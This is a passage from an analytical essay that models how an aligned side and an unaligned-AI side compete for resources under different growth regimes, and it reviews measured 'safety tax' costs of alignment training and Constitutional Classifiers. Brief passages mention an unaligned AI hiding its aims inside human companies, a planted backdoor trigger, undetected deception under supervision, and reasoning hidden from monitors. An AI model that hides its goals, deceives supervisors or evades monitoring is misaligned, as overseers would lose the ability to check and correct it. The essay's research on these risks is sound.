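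The size of that loss depends on λ/β. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate of about one-third for the economy as a whole, so a 10% penalty would leave technology 3.5% lower. For semiconductors, where research has been far more productive, they derive a value of about 5, and the same penalty would leave technology 41% lower.

Other economists have explained the same history with models in which a larger economy makes more kinds of product and researchers spread their effort across all of them. In these models, adding researchers does not speed up growth, but making each one 10% less effective slows it permanently. The record of steady growth fits these models as well as it fits Jones's, so we cannot use it to tell whether a penalty on research would compound.

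AI could also turn the level effect in Jones's model into a growth effect. If machines do the research, better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more machines to do research. If people still do most other work, this feedback raises the share of technology lost to a 10% penalty from 3.5% to about 5% when λ/β is one-third, and from 6% to 15% when it is three-fifths. When λ/β reaches 1, the loss grows forever, as it does when α reaches 1 in Solow's model. Above 1, growth itself keeps accelerating. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) trace this possibility to the same feedback.

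Full automation also increases the growth lost to slower research. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, output grows at 1/(1 − α) times the rate of technology. If technology improves 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year, output growth falls by 0.15 points when α is one-third, as it is today, and by 2 points when α is 0.95. A lasting difference in the pace of discovery that would be hard to notice now could therefore be decisive within a few centuries.

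The effect of a research penalty also depends on whether it reduces the number of researchers or slows each experiment. Doubling the number of researchers does not double progress if they have to wait for one another's results, and Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this limit will become more important when AI makes researchers plentiful. If progress depends on a long series of experiments, having 10% fewer AI researchers might make almost no difference, but a safety review that made each experiment take 10% longer would slow discovery by about 9%, however many researchers the aligned side had.

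All these loss estimates assume that each side uses only its own discoveries. If the aligned side can copy its rival's technology after a few years, slower research leaves it a few years behind instead of ever further behind.

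## What changes when growth speeds up with size

An economy that automates both its work and its research may grow faster as it gets bigger. Each side's growth rate would then depend on its current size. If two sides start out equal, one could lose nearly all its share of resources after a single 1% setback. A side that starts with a large majority of resources could still gain share despite a heavy efficiency penalty.

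One equation covers growth that slows down, holds steady or speeds up with size:

d*y*/d*t* = *k* *y*^*p*

Here *y* is a side's resources, *k* is its efficiency at turning resources into more resources, and *p* is the growth exponent. Dividing the growth rate, *k* *y*^*p*, by *y* gives the proportional growth rate, *k* *y*^(*p* − 1). When *p* is 1, the proportional rate is *k* at any size, so growth is exponential. As a side grows, this rate falls if *p* is below 1, as in Solow's model, and rises if *p* is above 1.

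### Results from the chemistry of early life

Researchers studying the origin of life worked out how competition depends on *p*. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012) recount in *The monetary growth order* that Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster discussed the equation in their theory of hypercycles, which are rings of molecules that help to copy one another. If a molecule needs another like it to make a copy, the number of successful meetings rises with the square of the concentration, so *p* is 2 and growth is hyperbolic. Eigen and Schuster thought that such a contest had fixed the genetic code, because no newcomer could displace the early winner.

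Growth slower than exponential has been observed in the laboratory. In 1986 von Kiedrowski made a piece of DNA six bases long that helped to assemble copies of itself from two shorter pieces. A new copy tends to stick to the strand it formed on, and neither can produce more copies until they separate. A larger fraction of strands are stuck at higher concentrations, which gives a *p* of ½ (parabolic growth). *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) credits Szathmáry and Gladkih with realising in 1989 that faster types do not eliminate slower ones under this kind of growth.

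Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, call the three outcomes survival of everyone (*p* below 1), of the fittest (*p* = 1) and of the first (*p* above 1). The solution of the equation shows why they differ. When *p* is below 1, the ratio of the two sides' sizes settles at

(*k*₁/*k*₂)^(1/(1 − *p*)),

whatever sizes they started with. If one type is a tenth as efficient as the other and *p* is ½, it ends up a hundredth as common but never disappears. When *p* is 1, the more efficient side takes everything in the end. When *p* is above 1, a side that starts at size *y*₀ would reach infinite size after a time

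1/((*p* − 1) *k* *y*₀^(*p* − 1)),

and the side with the shorter time takes everything. At *p* = 2 that time is 1/(*k* *y*₀), so the winner is the side with the larger product of efficiency and starting size.

The condition for winning can also be stated as a minimum starting share of resources. For *p* = 2, *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* derives this minimum as the rival's efficiency divided by the sum of both efficiencies. With a 10% efficiency penalty, the aligned side needs 1/1.9 of all resources, or 53%. The table gives the minimum share for other exponents.

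| Growth exponent (*p*) | Aligned side with a 10% penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Share settles at 45% from any start |
| 0.9 | Share settles at 26% from any start |
| 1 | Share falls towards zero from any start |
| 1.05 | Wins if it starts above 89% |
| 1.33 | Wins if it starts above 58% |
| 2 | Wins if it starts above 53% |

If *p* is just above 1, the aligned side needs a very large initial majority to win. With the same penalty, an aligned side that starts at 99% wins only if *p* is above about 1.023.

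The first two rows look much worse for the aligned side than Solow's model did, where a 10% penalty left it with about 98.8%. There, the aligned side also had 99% of the workers, which made its *k* larger. The table gives both sides equal access to whatever is scarce, so a small side catches up with a large one. At *p* = ½, the aligned side would lose a 99% majority after only 13 doublings of its rival. So when growth slows with size, a majority's protection comes from owning the scarce inputs rather than from being large.

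Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry proposed that central banks limit inequality by paying interest with the exponent *p* slightly below 1. At 5% interest, any deposit grows 148-fold in a century under ordinary compounding. With *p* at 0.95, one euro grows 87-fold and a billion euros only 5.5-fold. In *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest*, Szathmáry asks whether governments would need a common tax number to add up the accounts of people who split their money. A rule that sets *p* below 1 would hurt an aligned side with 99% of resources, because it would slow that side far more than a small rival.

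### How a one-off loss keeps widening

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, argues that advanced AI could push *p* above 1. At present a richer country can buy more machines, but it can't quickly buy more workers. With AI that does all human work, including physical work, it could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output and pay for more labour still. Combined with the feedback that already exists between output, machines and technology, this could make growth faster and faster. A country with an initial lead would then pull further ahead, even if its rivals were just as efficient. Davidson illustrates this with the *p* = 2 formula,

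*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Suppose two sides are equally efficient, but one starts at size 1 and the other at 0.99 because of a single 1% loss. If *k* is 1% a year, the larger side initially grows at 1% a year and would reach infinite size after 100 years.

| Year | Growth of the larger side | Smaller side's size compared with the larger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2-fold | 98% |
| 90 | 10-fold | 91% |
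| 99 | 100-fold | 50% |
| 99.9 | 1,000-fold | 9% |

The larger side would reach infinite size after 100 years and the smaller side after 101. Both follow the same curve, one year apart, and under this formula a side's size is inversely proportional to the time it has left. In year 99 the larger side has one year left and the smaller has two, so the smaller is half as big. The one-year delay has little effect on their relative sizes for most of the century, but as year 100 approaches, the larger side's share of the total approaches 100%.

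Under exponential growth, the same loss would have kept the smaller side at 99% of its rival's size permanently. A one-time setback from alignment, such as a delay for safety tests, is therefore much more dangerous between equals if the growth rate rises with size. The loss is also hard to see until late, because the smaller side is not even 10% behind until nine-tenths of the time has passed.

### Why a large majority can afford the penalty

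Accelerating growth helps an aligned side that starts far ahead. At *p* = 2, suppose the aligned side has 99 units and an efficiency of 0.9, while the unaligned side has 1 unit and an efficiency of 1. Multiplying size by efficiency gives 89.1 for the aligned side and 1 for its rival. By the time the aligned side's size becomes infinite in the model, its rival has grown by about 1%. Alignment would have to reduce the aligned side's efficiency by almost 99% before the rival could win.

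The growth penalty the aligned side can withstand shrinks quickly as the starting shares get closer. It is up to 33% if the aligned side starts with 60% of resources, but only about 4% if it starts with 51%. From an equal start, any lasting penalty drives the aligned side's share toward zero. With a 1% penalty, the aligned side is half the size of its rival when the rival has grown 100-fold, and 9% of its size when the rival has grown 1,000-fold.

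A head start matters much more when growth speeds up with size than under exponential growth, where it gains a side little time. At *p* = 2, halving a side's starting size hurts its chances exactly as much as halving its efficiency.

But the majority has this advantage only if it grows as one economy. Christiano's 99% might instead be 99 separate human groups, each as large as the single AI coalition. If the groups don't trade or share technology with each other, each has a size of 1 and an efficiency of 0.9, so the AI is ahead of every one of them. By the time the AI has grown 1,000-fold, each group has grown about 10-fold, and the AI has slightly more than all 99 combined. This takes the AI ten doublings, whereas under exponential growth with a 10% gap it would take 66. Taylor's strategy of splitting the majority into groups that each imitate the minority would therefore be a serious mistake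 when growth speeds up with size.

### Trade and the boundaries of a bloc

Davidson uses the same reasoning to object to his own argument. If two countries trade extensively, the inputs to growth come from both, so their combined size determines how fast they grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world on its own, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. On this view, a country or trading bloc can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. According to Forethought's essay, the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

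Trade between the aligned and unaligned sides would remove the majority's advantage. Each side's growth rate can be modeled as its own efficiency multiplied by a shared factor that depends on the size of the whole economy, the form that *Struggle for Existence* (2018) uses for competing populations. The aligned side then always grows at 1 − τ times its rival's rate, so the relative gap δ equals the penalty τ however fast growth becomes. With a 10% penalty, a 99% majority lasts 66 doublings, as it did under exponential growth.

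Meszéna and Szathmáry found the matching result for molecules whose growth slows with size. A rare type has an advantage and survives if each type's growth depends on its own numbers, but if growth depends on the total, rarity brings no advantage and the fitter type wins. So whether *p* is above or below 1, a side's size affects the contest only if the benefits or costs of that size fall on that side alone.

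A majority that refused to trade with a small rival would lose very little growth. At *p* = 2, an aligned side with 99% of resources would grow about 1% more slowly without this trade, while the rival would grow 99% more slowly. A bloc with 60% would grow 40% more slowly. Either bloc would also have to know whom to exclude, and it would not know if an unaligned AI had hidden its aims and was working inside the bloc's own companies.

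Davidson also considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips require many essential steps in different countries, and an American bloc that stopped trading might have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. He replies that the setback could be temporary. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to negotiate trade on terms that preserved its lead. When output doubles every year or faster, a short period of slower growth is a small loss compared with the benefit of lasting dominance.

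That reply holds only if the damage falls about equally on both sides. If a bloc with 60% of output lost two-thirds of it and its rivals lost nothing, it would have half their output and would lose the contest. Davidson is more convinced by the objection that laggards could copy the leader's technology.

A coalition may also hesitate to start excluding people. In Davidson's example, 100 people have equal shares of output, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a single government could still hold a bloc together. An aligned side united mainly by its fear of unaligned AI would have reason to worry about what its members would do once that danger passed.

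### Will growth accelerate at all?

The distant past offers some evidence that larger societies grow faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argued that more people produce more ideas, and that better technology then supports more people. His model predicts that a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which means *p* = 2, and he found that this fits most of history. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last Ice Age. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his ranking of their technology in 1500. The Old World, the largest region, came first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania, which lacked even bone needles.

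Size should matter in this situation because ideas spread inside each region but not between them. But four regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size. Two sides that share a planet and an internet are also unlikely to be as isolated as Tasmania was. And in recent history growth has been roughly exponential, with countries doubling their output about every 30 years.

Recent models disagree about whether AI would bring acceleration back. Davidson and colleagues modeled automated research and found that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the first loop, technology in one field speeds up research in others, and in the second, higher output funds more research. When they simulated full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth became infinite within six years.

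*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the second loop to single companies. Better AI brings in revenue, which buys more computing power to build even better AI. It describes this loop as already happening, and argues that the loop could speed up AI progress even without much effect on the wider economy. One company could therefore pull ahead of its competitors while national growth figures still looked normal.

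The research equation used earlier for slower discovery gives a rough estimate of *p*. Suppose machines do all the work and research, output equals technology multiplied by capital, and each side spends fixed fractions of its output on research and new capital. With λ = 1 and β = 3, which matches the economy-wide estimate of one-third for λ/β, technology eventually becomes proportional to the cube root of capital. New capital is then proportional to *K* × *K*^(1/3), so *p* is about 1.33. If land and other fixed inputs earn 5% of income, *p* falls to about 1.28. If they earn more than a third, *p* falls below 1 and growth no longer accelerates.

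Jones and Tonetti expect that tasks still done by people will slow this acceleration, though growth would keep speeding up for at least 50 years. Davidson and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The two groups differ mainly over how soon machines will take over the last essential tasks.

Most economists expect much slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for American growth was about 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median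 forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

The economists' doubts therefore extend beyond AI. They pointed to the decades businesses took to benefit from electricity, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a rich country. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect growth of only 3.5% two decades after robots have learned to do nearly all industrial work, since those robots could also build the power plants.

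If larger blocs or companies were growing faster than smaller ones because of their size, that would be evidence that *p* is above 1 for each side. Faster world growth alone would not show this. If new technology reached everyone at once, world growth could rise from 3% to 30% without widening anyone's lead.

### When acceleration runs into limits

No economy can reach infinite size, so growth must depart from the formula at some point, and it might reach a maximum speed first. Suppose factories cannot double in less than a month. In the example of the two sides that start at 1 and 0.99, the larger side reaches that speed after growing about 830-fold, and the smaller side reaches it a year later. The larger side doubles another 12 times during that year. After that, both sides grow equally fast, and the ratio stays at more than 4,000 to 1 for as long as both have room to grow. By the end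 of that year, the larger side has doubled about 22 times in total, which is more than the sunlight reaching Earth would allow.

Once the growth rate reaches a maximum, growth is exponential again, so an efficiency penalty that lowers the aligned side's maximum rate compounds as before. An aligned majority that multiplied its lead while growth was accelerating could withstand this penalty for much longer than one that had not.

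A limit on size shrinks the lead instead of widening it. If each side has its own territory and stops growing at 1,000 times its original resources, the smaller side fills its territory about a year after the larger one does, and the gap almost disappears. The delay would then matter only if the larger side spent that year taking unclaimed territory.

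## How large the penalty is and what happens as it shrinks

Most of the calculations so far assumed a constant efficiency penalty, usually 10%. Researchers have measured how several safety methods affect the performance of real AI systems, and the results range from a small gain to the loss of half a model's test score. Some of these losses have also shrunk quickly. If the penalty shrinks fast enough, the aligned side loses only a limited part of its resource share, even if growth never stops.

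### Early measurements

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested one of the simplest alignment methods, showing a language model examples of good behaviour before each task. Their prompt was 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. They tried it on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On two programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised the scores of the two largest. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores at every size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions moved the scores much more than the prompt did, so a penalty this small is hard to measure reliably.

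In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained GPT-3 using people's ratings of its answers. Raters preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a retrained model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the original. The penalty was therefore negative for the requests that customers sent. Scores did fall on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing some of the original training back in reversed most of that loss. The retraining used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

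These models are now far behind the best ones, and much of their retraining taught them to follow instructions. An unaligned AI that runs other AI systems also needs them to follow its instructions. Both sides would have to do that part of the retraining, so it would not create a growth gap.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports how safety training affected a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Before retraining, the model averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of a set of harmful questions. The researchers then retrained it on 1,000 examples of safe responses. When the examples were short refusals, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the reasoning score fell to 32.5%. When the examples included long reasoning, the model scored 56.3% but still gave harmful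 answers to 30.8% of the questions.

A second model lost only one point on the science test when trained on the long examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost so little because a closely related model had written those examples. But its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points on the same test and became no safer. A low penalty is therefore useful only if the training also makes the model safer, and two methods can be compared fairly only at the same level of safety.

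Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. Others have tried to avoid it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that uses shorter reasoning in the safety examples and another that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the loss, but a slight loss remains. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, finds that the trade-off depends on how researchers train and test the model, and warns against assuming that some loss is inevitable. The disagreement matters because even a small permanent penalty can reduce resource share more than a large temporary one.

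### Newer measurements

Some recent methods barely lower models' scores on standard tests. *Thomson* (2026) describes a way of retraining existing models to change their behaviour. At two model sizes, the method raised the score for the intended behaviour by about 75 points, while general capability stayed within one point of its starting level. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment data to a model's initial training and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

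Standard tests can miss part of the penalty, however. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four models with versions whose refusal mechanism had been removed. They asked harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and another AI judged which answer was more helpful. In most cases the judge preferred the unrestricted version more often in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the difference. The original models answered, but their answers tended to be less practical and less complete. Since the questions were chosen to trigger safety training, the results do not measure how much quality people lose in ordinary work.

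The size of the penalty also depends on how researchers define it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, and counts any improvement as zero. An average of such figures would be too high, because gains would not offset losses.

Safety can also restrict how developers build a model. Today they can read a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models which reason in continuous internal states, instead of words, would be harder to monitor. If such models turned out to be more efficient, an aligned side that refused to use them would be at a disadvantage on every task. That penalty could grow as its rival improved the design.

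### The falling cost of checking every answer

The clearest record of a shrinking penalty comes from Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that the AI company Anthropic uses to screen conversations with its main models. They block questions and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They guard against people who misuse an AI rather than an AI with aims of its own, but an aligned side might also want to check everything its AI produces, and the penalty for doing so could be similar.

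The prototype refused too many harmless questions and took a lot of computing power to run. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an improved version needed 23.7% more computing power than the unguarded model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

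*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with three successors. The table gives each system's extra compute as a percentage of the earlier design's, and the share of real requests each system refused.

| System | Extra computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
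| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Simple probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Checking each answer together with its question gave better protection but raised the computing power required by half. The final system needs less because it starts with a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the main model has already produced. The probe uses almost no computing power and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of about 1% extra computing power when the system guards Claude Opus 4.0.

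The compute overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year, which is more than four halvings. This is only one safeguard, though, and the percentage also depends on the model it guards, since the same classifier adds a smaller fraction to the compute of a larger model. Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's published figures of 0.38% for the old system and 0.05% for the new one suggest. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests, and compared with that, refusals fell by about a third.

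### From a measured cost to a growth gap

The efficiency penalty τ from extra computing power depends on how much of the aligned side's spending goes on computing. Suppose a safety method needs 20% more computing power and computing makes up half of all costs. Total costs then rise by 10%, so each unit of resources produces 1/1.1, or 0.909, of what it did before, and τ is 9.1%. The one-half share is an assumption. If computing made up a tenth of costs, τ would be about 2%.

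How much the 20% of extra computing power matters depends on whether the loss slows reinvestment. If the loss lowers output only once, the aligned side's odds fall from 99 to 90 and its share from 99% to 98.9%. If it recurs in every round, as in the AK model, δ exceeds τ. With 7% depreciation, δ is about 22% when the unaligned side grows at 5% a year and 10% when it doubles every year. After 44 doublings, roughly the limit set by the Sun's energy, the aligned side would have 11% of resources at the slower growth rate and 82% at the faster one.

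For the classifiers, the same assumptions with annual doubling give a final share of 74% at the 2025 overhead and 98.8% at the 2026 overhead. These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because classifiers add to the cost of running a model but not of training it.

A lower test score is harder to convert into τ. For the model whose score fell from 63.4% to 56.3%, suppose users can check each answer at little cost and retry if it is wrong, and that each attempt has the same chance of success. They would need 13% more attempts on average. If computing is half of all costs, that gives a τ of about 6%.

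If users can't check the answers, a small loss of accuracy may do far more harm. A project with 100 steps that must all succeed has a 37% chance of success if each step is 99% reliable. At 98% reliability the chance falls to 13%, so losing one point on each step would cut the number of successful projects by almost two-thirds.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends converting a loss of capability into computing power by estimating how much training an unaligned model would need to reach the same lower score. If half the training would be enough, alignment has in effect doubled the cost of training. If training makes up a tenth of total costs, that adds 10% to the total. The paper also keeps the sign of the result, so gains from alignment can offset losses.

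Lost quality matters for growth only if it reduces what people buy or reinvest. The newest classifier system refuses only one question in 2,000, which hardly changes total output. The effect could be larger if refusals were concentrated in research that the economy depends on. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used by itself, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

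### Adding up a shrinking gap

When the relative gap changes over time, the total loss depends on the sum of its values over all the doublings:

*R* = *R*₀ × 2^(−(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ*ₙ*)),

where δ₁ is the gap during the first doubling, δ₂ the gap during the second, and so on. If the gap shrinks smoothly from δ₀ and halves every *h* doublings, the sum approaches

δ₀ × *h* / ln 2.

If the gap starts at 30% and halves every five doublings, the sum is 0.3 × 5/0.693, or 2.16. The aligned side's odds therefore fall by a factor of 2^2.16, or about 4.5. If it starts with odds of 99 to 1, it ends with odds of 22 to 1, or a share of 96%, however long growth continues.

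| How the 30% gap changes | Fall in the odds after 44 doublings | Aligned share, from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30% | 9,400-fold | 1% |
| Halves every 20 doublings | 109-fold | 48% |
| Halves every 10 doublings | 17-fold | 85% |
| Halves every 5 doublings | 4.5-fold | 96% |
| Same, but towards a floor of 5% | 16-fold | 86% |
| Falls as one over time, reaching half after 5 doublings | 11-fold | 90% |

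In the fifth row, the part of the gap above 5% halves every five doublings, but the remaining 5% is permanent. The aligned side loses more from the permanent part than from the entire temporary part, and the permanent part keeps halving the odds every 20 doublings for as long as growth lasts.

In the last row, the gap falls to half its starting size after five doublings, a third after ten and a quarter after fifteen. It gets as close to zero as one likes, but the sum has no upper limit, so the loss of share never stops. Mathematically,

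*R* = *R*₀ × (1 + *n*/5)^(−1.04),

where *n* is the number of doublings. A 99% majority would last about 410 doublings, far beyond the limit set by the Sun's energy, so in practice this case is less dangerous than a floor of 5%. A gap that falls faster than one over time, for example as one over time squared, costs only a limited amount.

If growth never stops and the gap halves every *h* doublings, the aligned side keeps its majority whenever the starting gap δ₀ times *h* is less than the natural logarithm of its starting odds. If the aligned side starts with 99%, that logarithm is 4.6, so a 30% gap must halve at least once every 15 doublings. If it starts with 60%, its odds are only 1.5, and the same gap must halve about every 1.35 doublings.

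The formula also shows that halving the starting gap helps as much as making it shrink twice as fast. With *h* = 5, half the total loss in the logarithm of the odds comes in the first five doublings. Research that cuts the penalty before rapid growth begins therefore helps much more than research that makes the same cut later.

### Does the penalty fall with growth or with time?

A gap that halves every five doublings of the economy also halves every five years if the economy doubles once a year. At other speeds, the two rates of halving can differ greatly. The table shows the aligned side's share after 44 doublings when the gap starts at 30% and halves every five years.

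| Doubling time | Doublings before the gap halves | Aligned share, from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 0.2 | 98.9% |
| 1 year | 5 | 96% |
| 1 month | 60 | 7% |

With monthly doubling, the aligned side loses its majority after about two years, before the gap has fallen by a third. We therefore need to know whether safety methods improve with experience, which could build up faster in a faster-growing economy, or only with time.

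Other technologies offer some evidence. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This is now called Wright's law, and economists call the pattern an experience curve. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these and other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each one, they used data up to a certain year to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law did almost as well.

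The result was so close because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially. When production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year, so the two laws make the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found the same small advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction. The data are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if growth suddenly became ten times faster, which is the case that matters here.

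Space launch is a recent example of a fast experience curve. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into space fell by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the total payload capacity launched so far, or about 21% for each doubling. If the relative gap started at 30% and fell by 21% with each doubling of safety experience, and that experience doubled whenever the unaligned side's resources did, the aligned side would end with about 97.6% of resources.

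Now suppose a research team of fixed size starts with ten years of experience and adds one more each year, while the unaligned side doubles every year. After 44 years, the team's experience has grown only 5.4-fold. On the same learning curve, the gap has fallen from 30% to 17%, and the aligned side's share is down to 14%. The rate of learning is the same in both cases, but in the first the amount of safety work grows with the economy.

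AI could help safety work keep pace by doing much of the research, and wider use would reveal more faults. But some steps might be hard to speed up. A fault that appears only after a year of use takes a year to find, however many researchers look for it, and people may need time to decide what they want an AI to do. Unless the aligned side shortened these steps, the growth-rate gap would shrink less with each doubling as growth sped up.

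Experience curves are also an imperfect guide because they track the cost of a product, while the penalty depends on one cost relative to another. If safety checks and the models they check become cheaper at the same rate, the penalty stays the same. The classifiers' overhead fell because their designers reused work the main model was already doing, not just because computing became cheaper.

Forecasts are uncertain even for well-measured technologies. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected solar electricity to cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, but gave a typical range of 0.4 to 11 cents. If a forecast of the relative gap were equally uncertain, an expected 2% could turn out to be 0.4% or 11%. Over 44 doublings, a constant 0.4% gap would leave the aligned side with 98.9% of resources, and an 11% gap with 78%.

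### When the penalty grows with capability

More capable AI may be harder to align, in which case the penalty could rise despite better methods. Canale proposes measuring this separately for each kind of fault. If *N* is the size of a model, the effort needed to bring a fault below a chosen level is

*B* = *a* *N*^α,

where *a* is a constant and α here is a measure of difficulty, not capital's share of income. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to *N*, the fraction of it spent on the fault changes as *N*^(α − 1). That fraction shrinks if α is below 1 and grows if α is above 1.

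Canale first estimated α from public data on models trained to resist inputs designed to fool them. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The computing power needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew as *N*^0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of the computing power used in initial training, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. But the small models went through more rounds of training than the large ones, so this estimate of α may be too low.

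Canale then ran a pilot study on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated preferences for things such as power and wealth. For sycophancy (agreeing with the user), it was 0.89, too close to 1 to tell whether the burden was shrinking. But for the first two faults, the exponent rose towards 1 among the largest models.

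We would expect a rising exponent if the total cost combines several faults with different values of α. Canale proves that the faults whose cost grows fastest make up a growing share of such a total, so a trend fitted to small models will underestimate the cost for large ones. Suppose one safety cost creates a gap of 10% that halves every five doublings, while another creates a gap of 0.1% that doubles every five. The combined gap falls to about 2% after 17 doublings, and the problem might seem nearly solved. By the 44th doubling, the gap is 45%. The aligned side still has 87% of resources because most of the increase in the gap came late, but it would soon lose its majority if growth continued.

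Today's measurements also cover only faults that researchers know how to detect. In one part of the pilot, Canale planted a hidden behaviour that appeared only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Training that used the trigger removed the behaviour from the five models with 128 to 256 examples, but training without it left the behaviour in four of them. Fixing a known fault can therefore take very little training, while the amount needed to fix an unknown one is impossible to state. If people can build a very capable AI but have no reliable way to align it, however many resources they use, the penalty is in effect 100% for everything that only such an AI can do.

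Supervision may become harder once AI systems are more capable than the people or models supervising them. Canale cites research in which supervision succeeded less often as the capability gap grew, and in which weaker supervisors drew out only part of a stronger model's ability. But in another study, where a lie detector that caught 99% of lies helped supervise training, undetected deception was less common in the largest model tested (14%) than in the smallest (34%). If supervision falls behind, the aligned side might have to use weaker systems that it can still check. Its penalty would then be the difference in output between those systems and the best ones available, which could be much larger than any penalty measured so far for safety training or classifiers.

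## Copying and catch-up growth

If the aligned side makes discoveries more slowly than its rival, it can still copy some of the rival's. The further ahead the rival gets, the more there is to copy, so the gap in technology may eventually stop growing. The aligned side's share of resources would then settle at a lower level instead of shrinking every year.

### Why the gap can stop growing

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps described a follower whose technology improves faster the further it lags behind the best available. A simple version of their idea tracks *g*, the natural logarithm of the leader's technology level divided by the follower's. Suppose the follower would fall behind by *s* a year if it relied on its own research, and copying closes a fraction φ of the gap each year. Then

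d*g*/d*t* = *s* − φ*g*.

At first there is little to copy, so the follower falls behind at almost the full rate *s*. As the gap *g* widens, copying closes more of it each year, until the gap stops growing at *g* = *s*/φ. The follower then stays at e^(−*s*/φ) of the leader's level.

If *s* is 2% and φ is 5%, the gap settles at 0.4, which leaves the follower at 67% of the leader's level. The follower would fall to 82% after 14 years and 70% after 46 if the two started equal. Without copying, it would be at 14% after a century and still falling. If each side's output is proportional to its technology and nothing else changes, an aligned side that starts with 99% of output ends with 98.5%.

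The table gives the follower's final level for other values.

| Yearly disadvantage (*s*) | φ = 2% | φ = 5% | φ = 20% | φ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 61% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 points | 37% | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 7 points | 3% | 25% | 70% | 93% |

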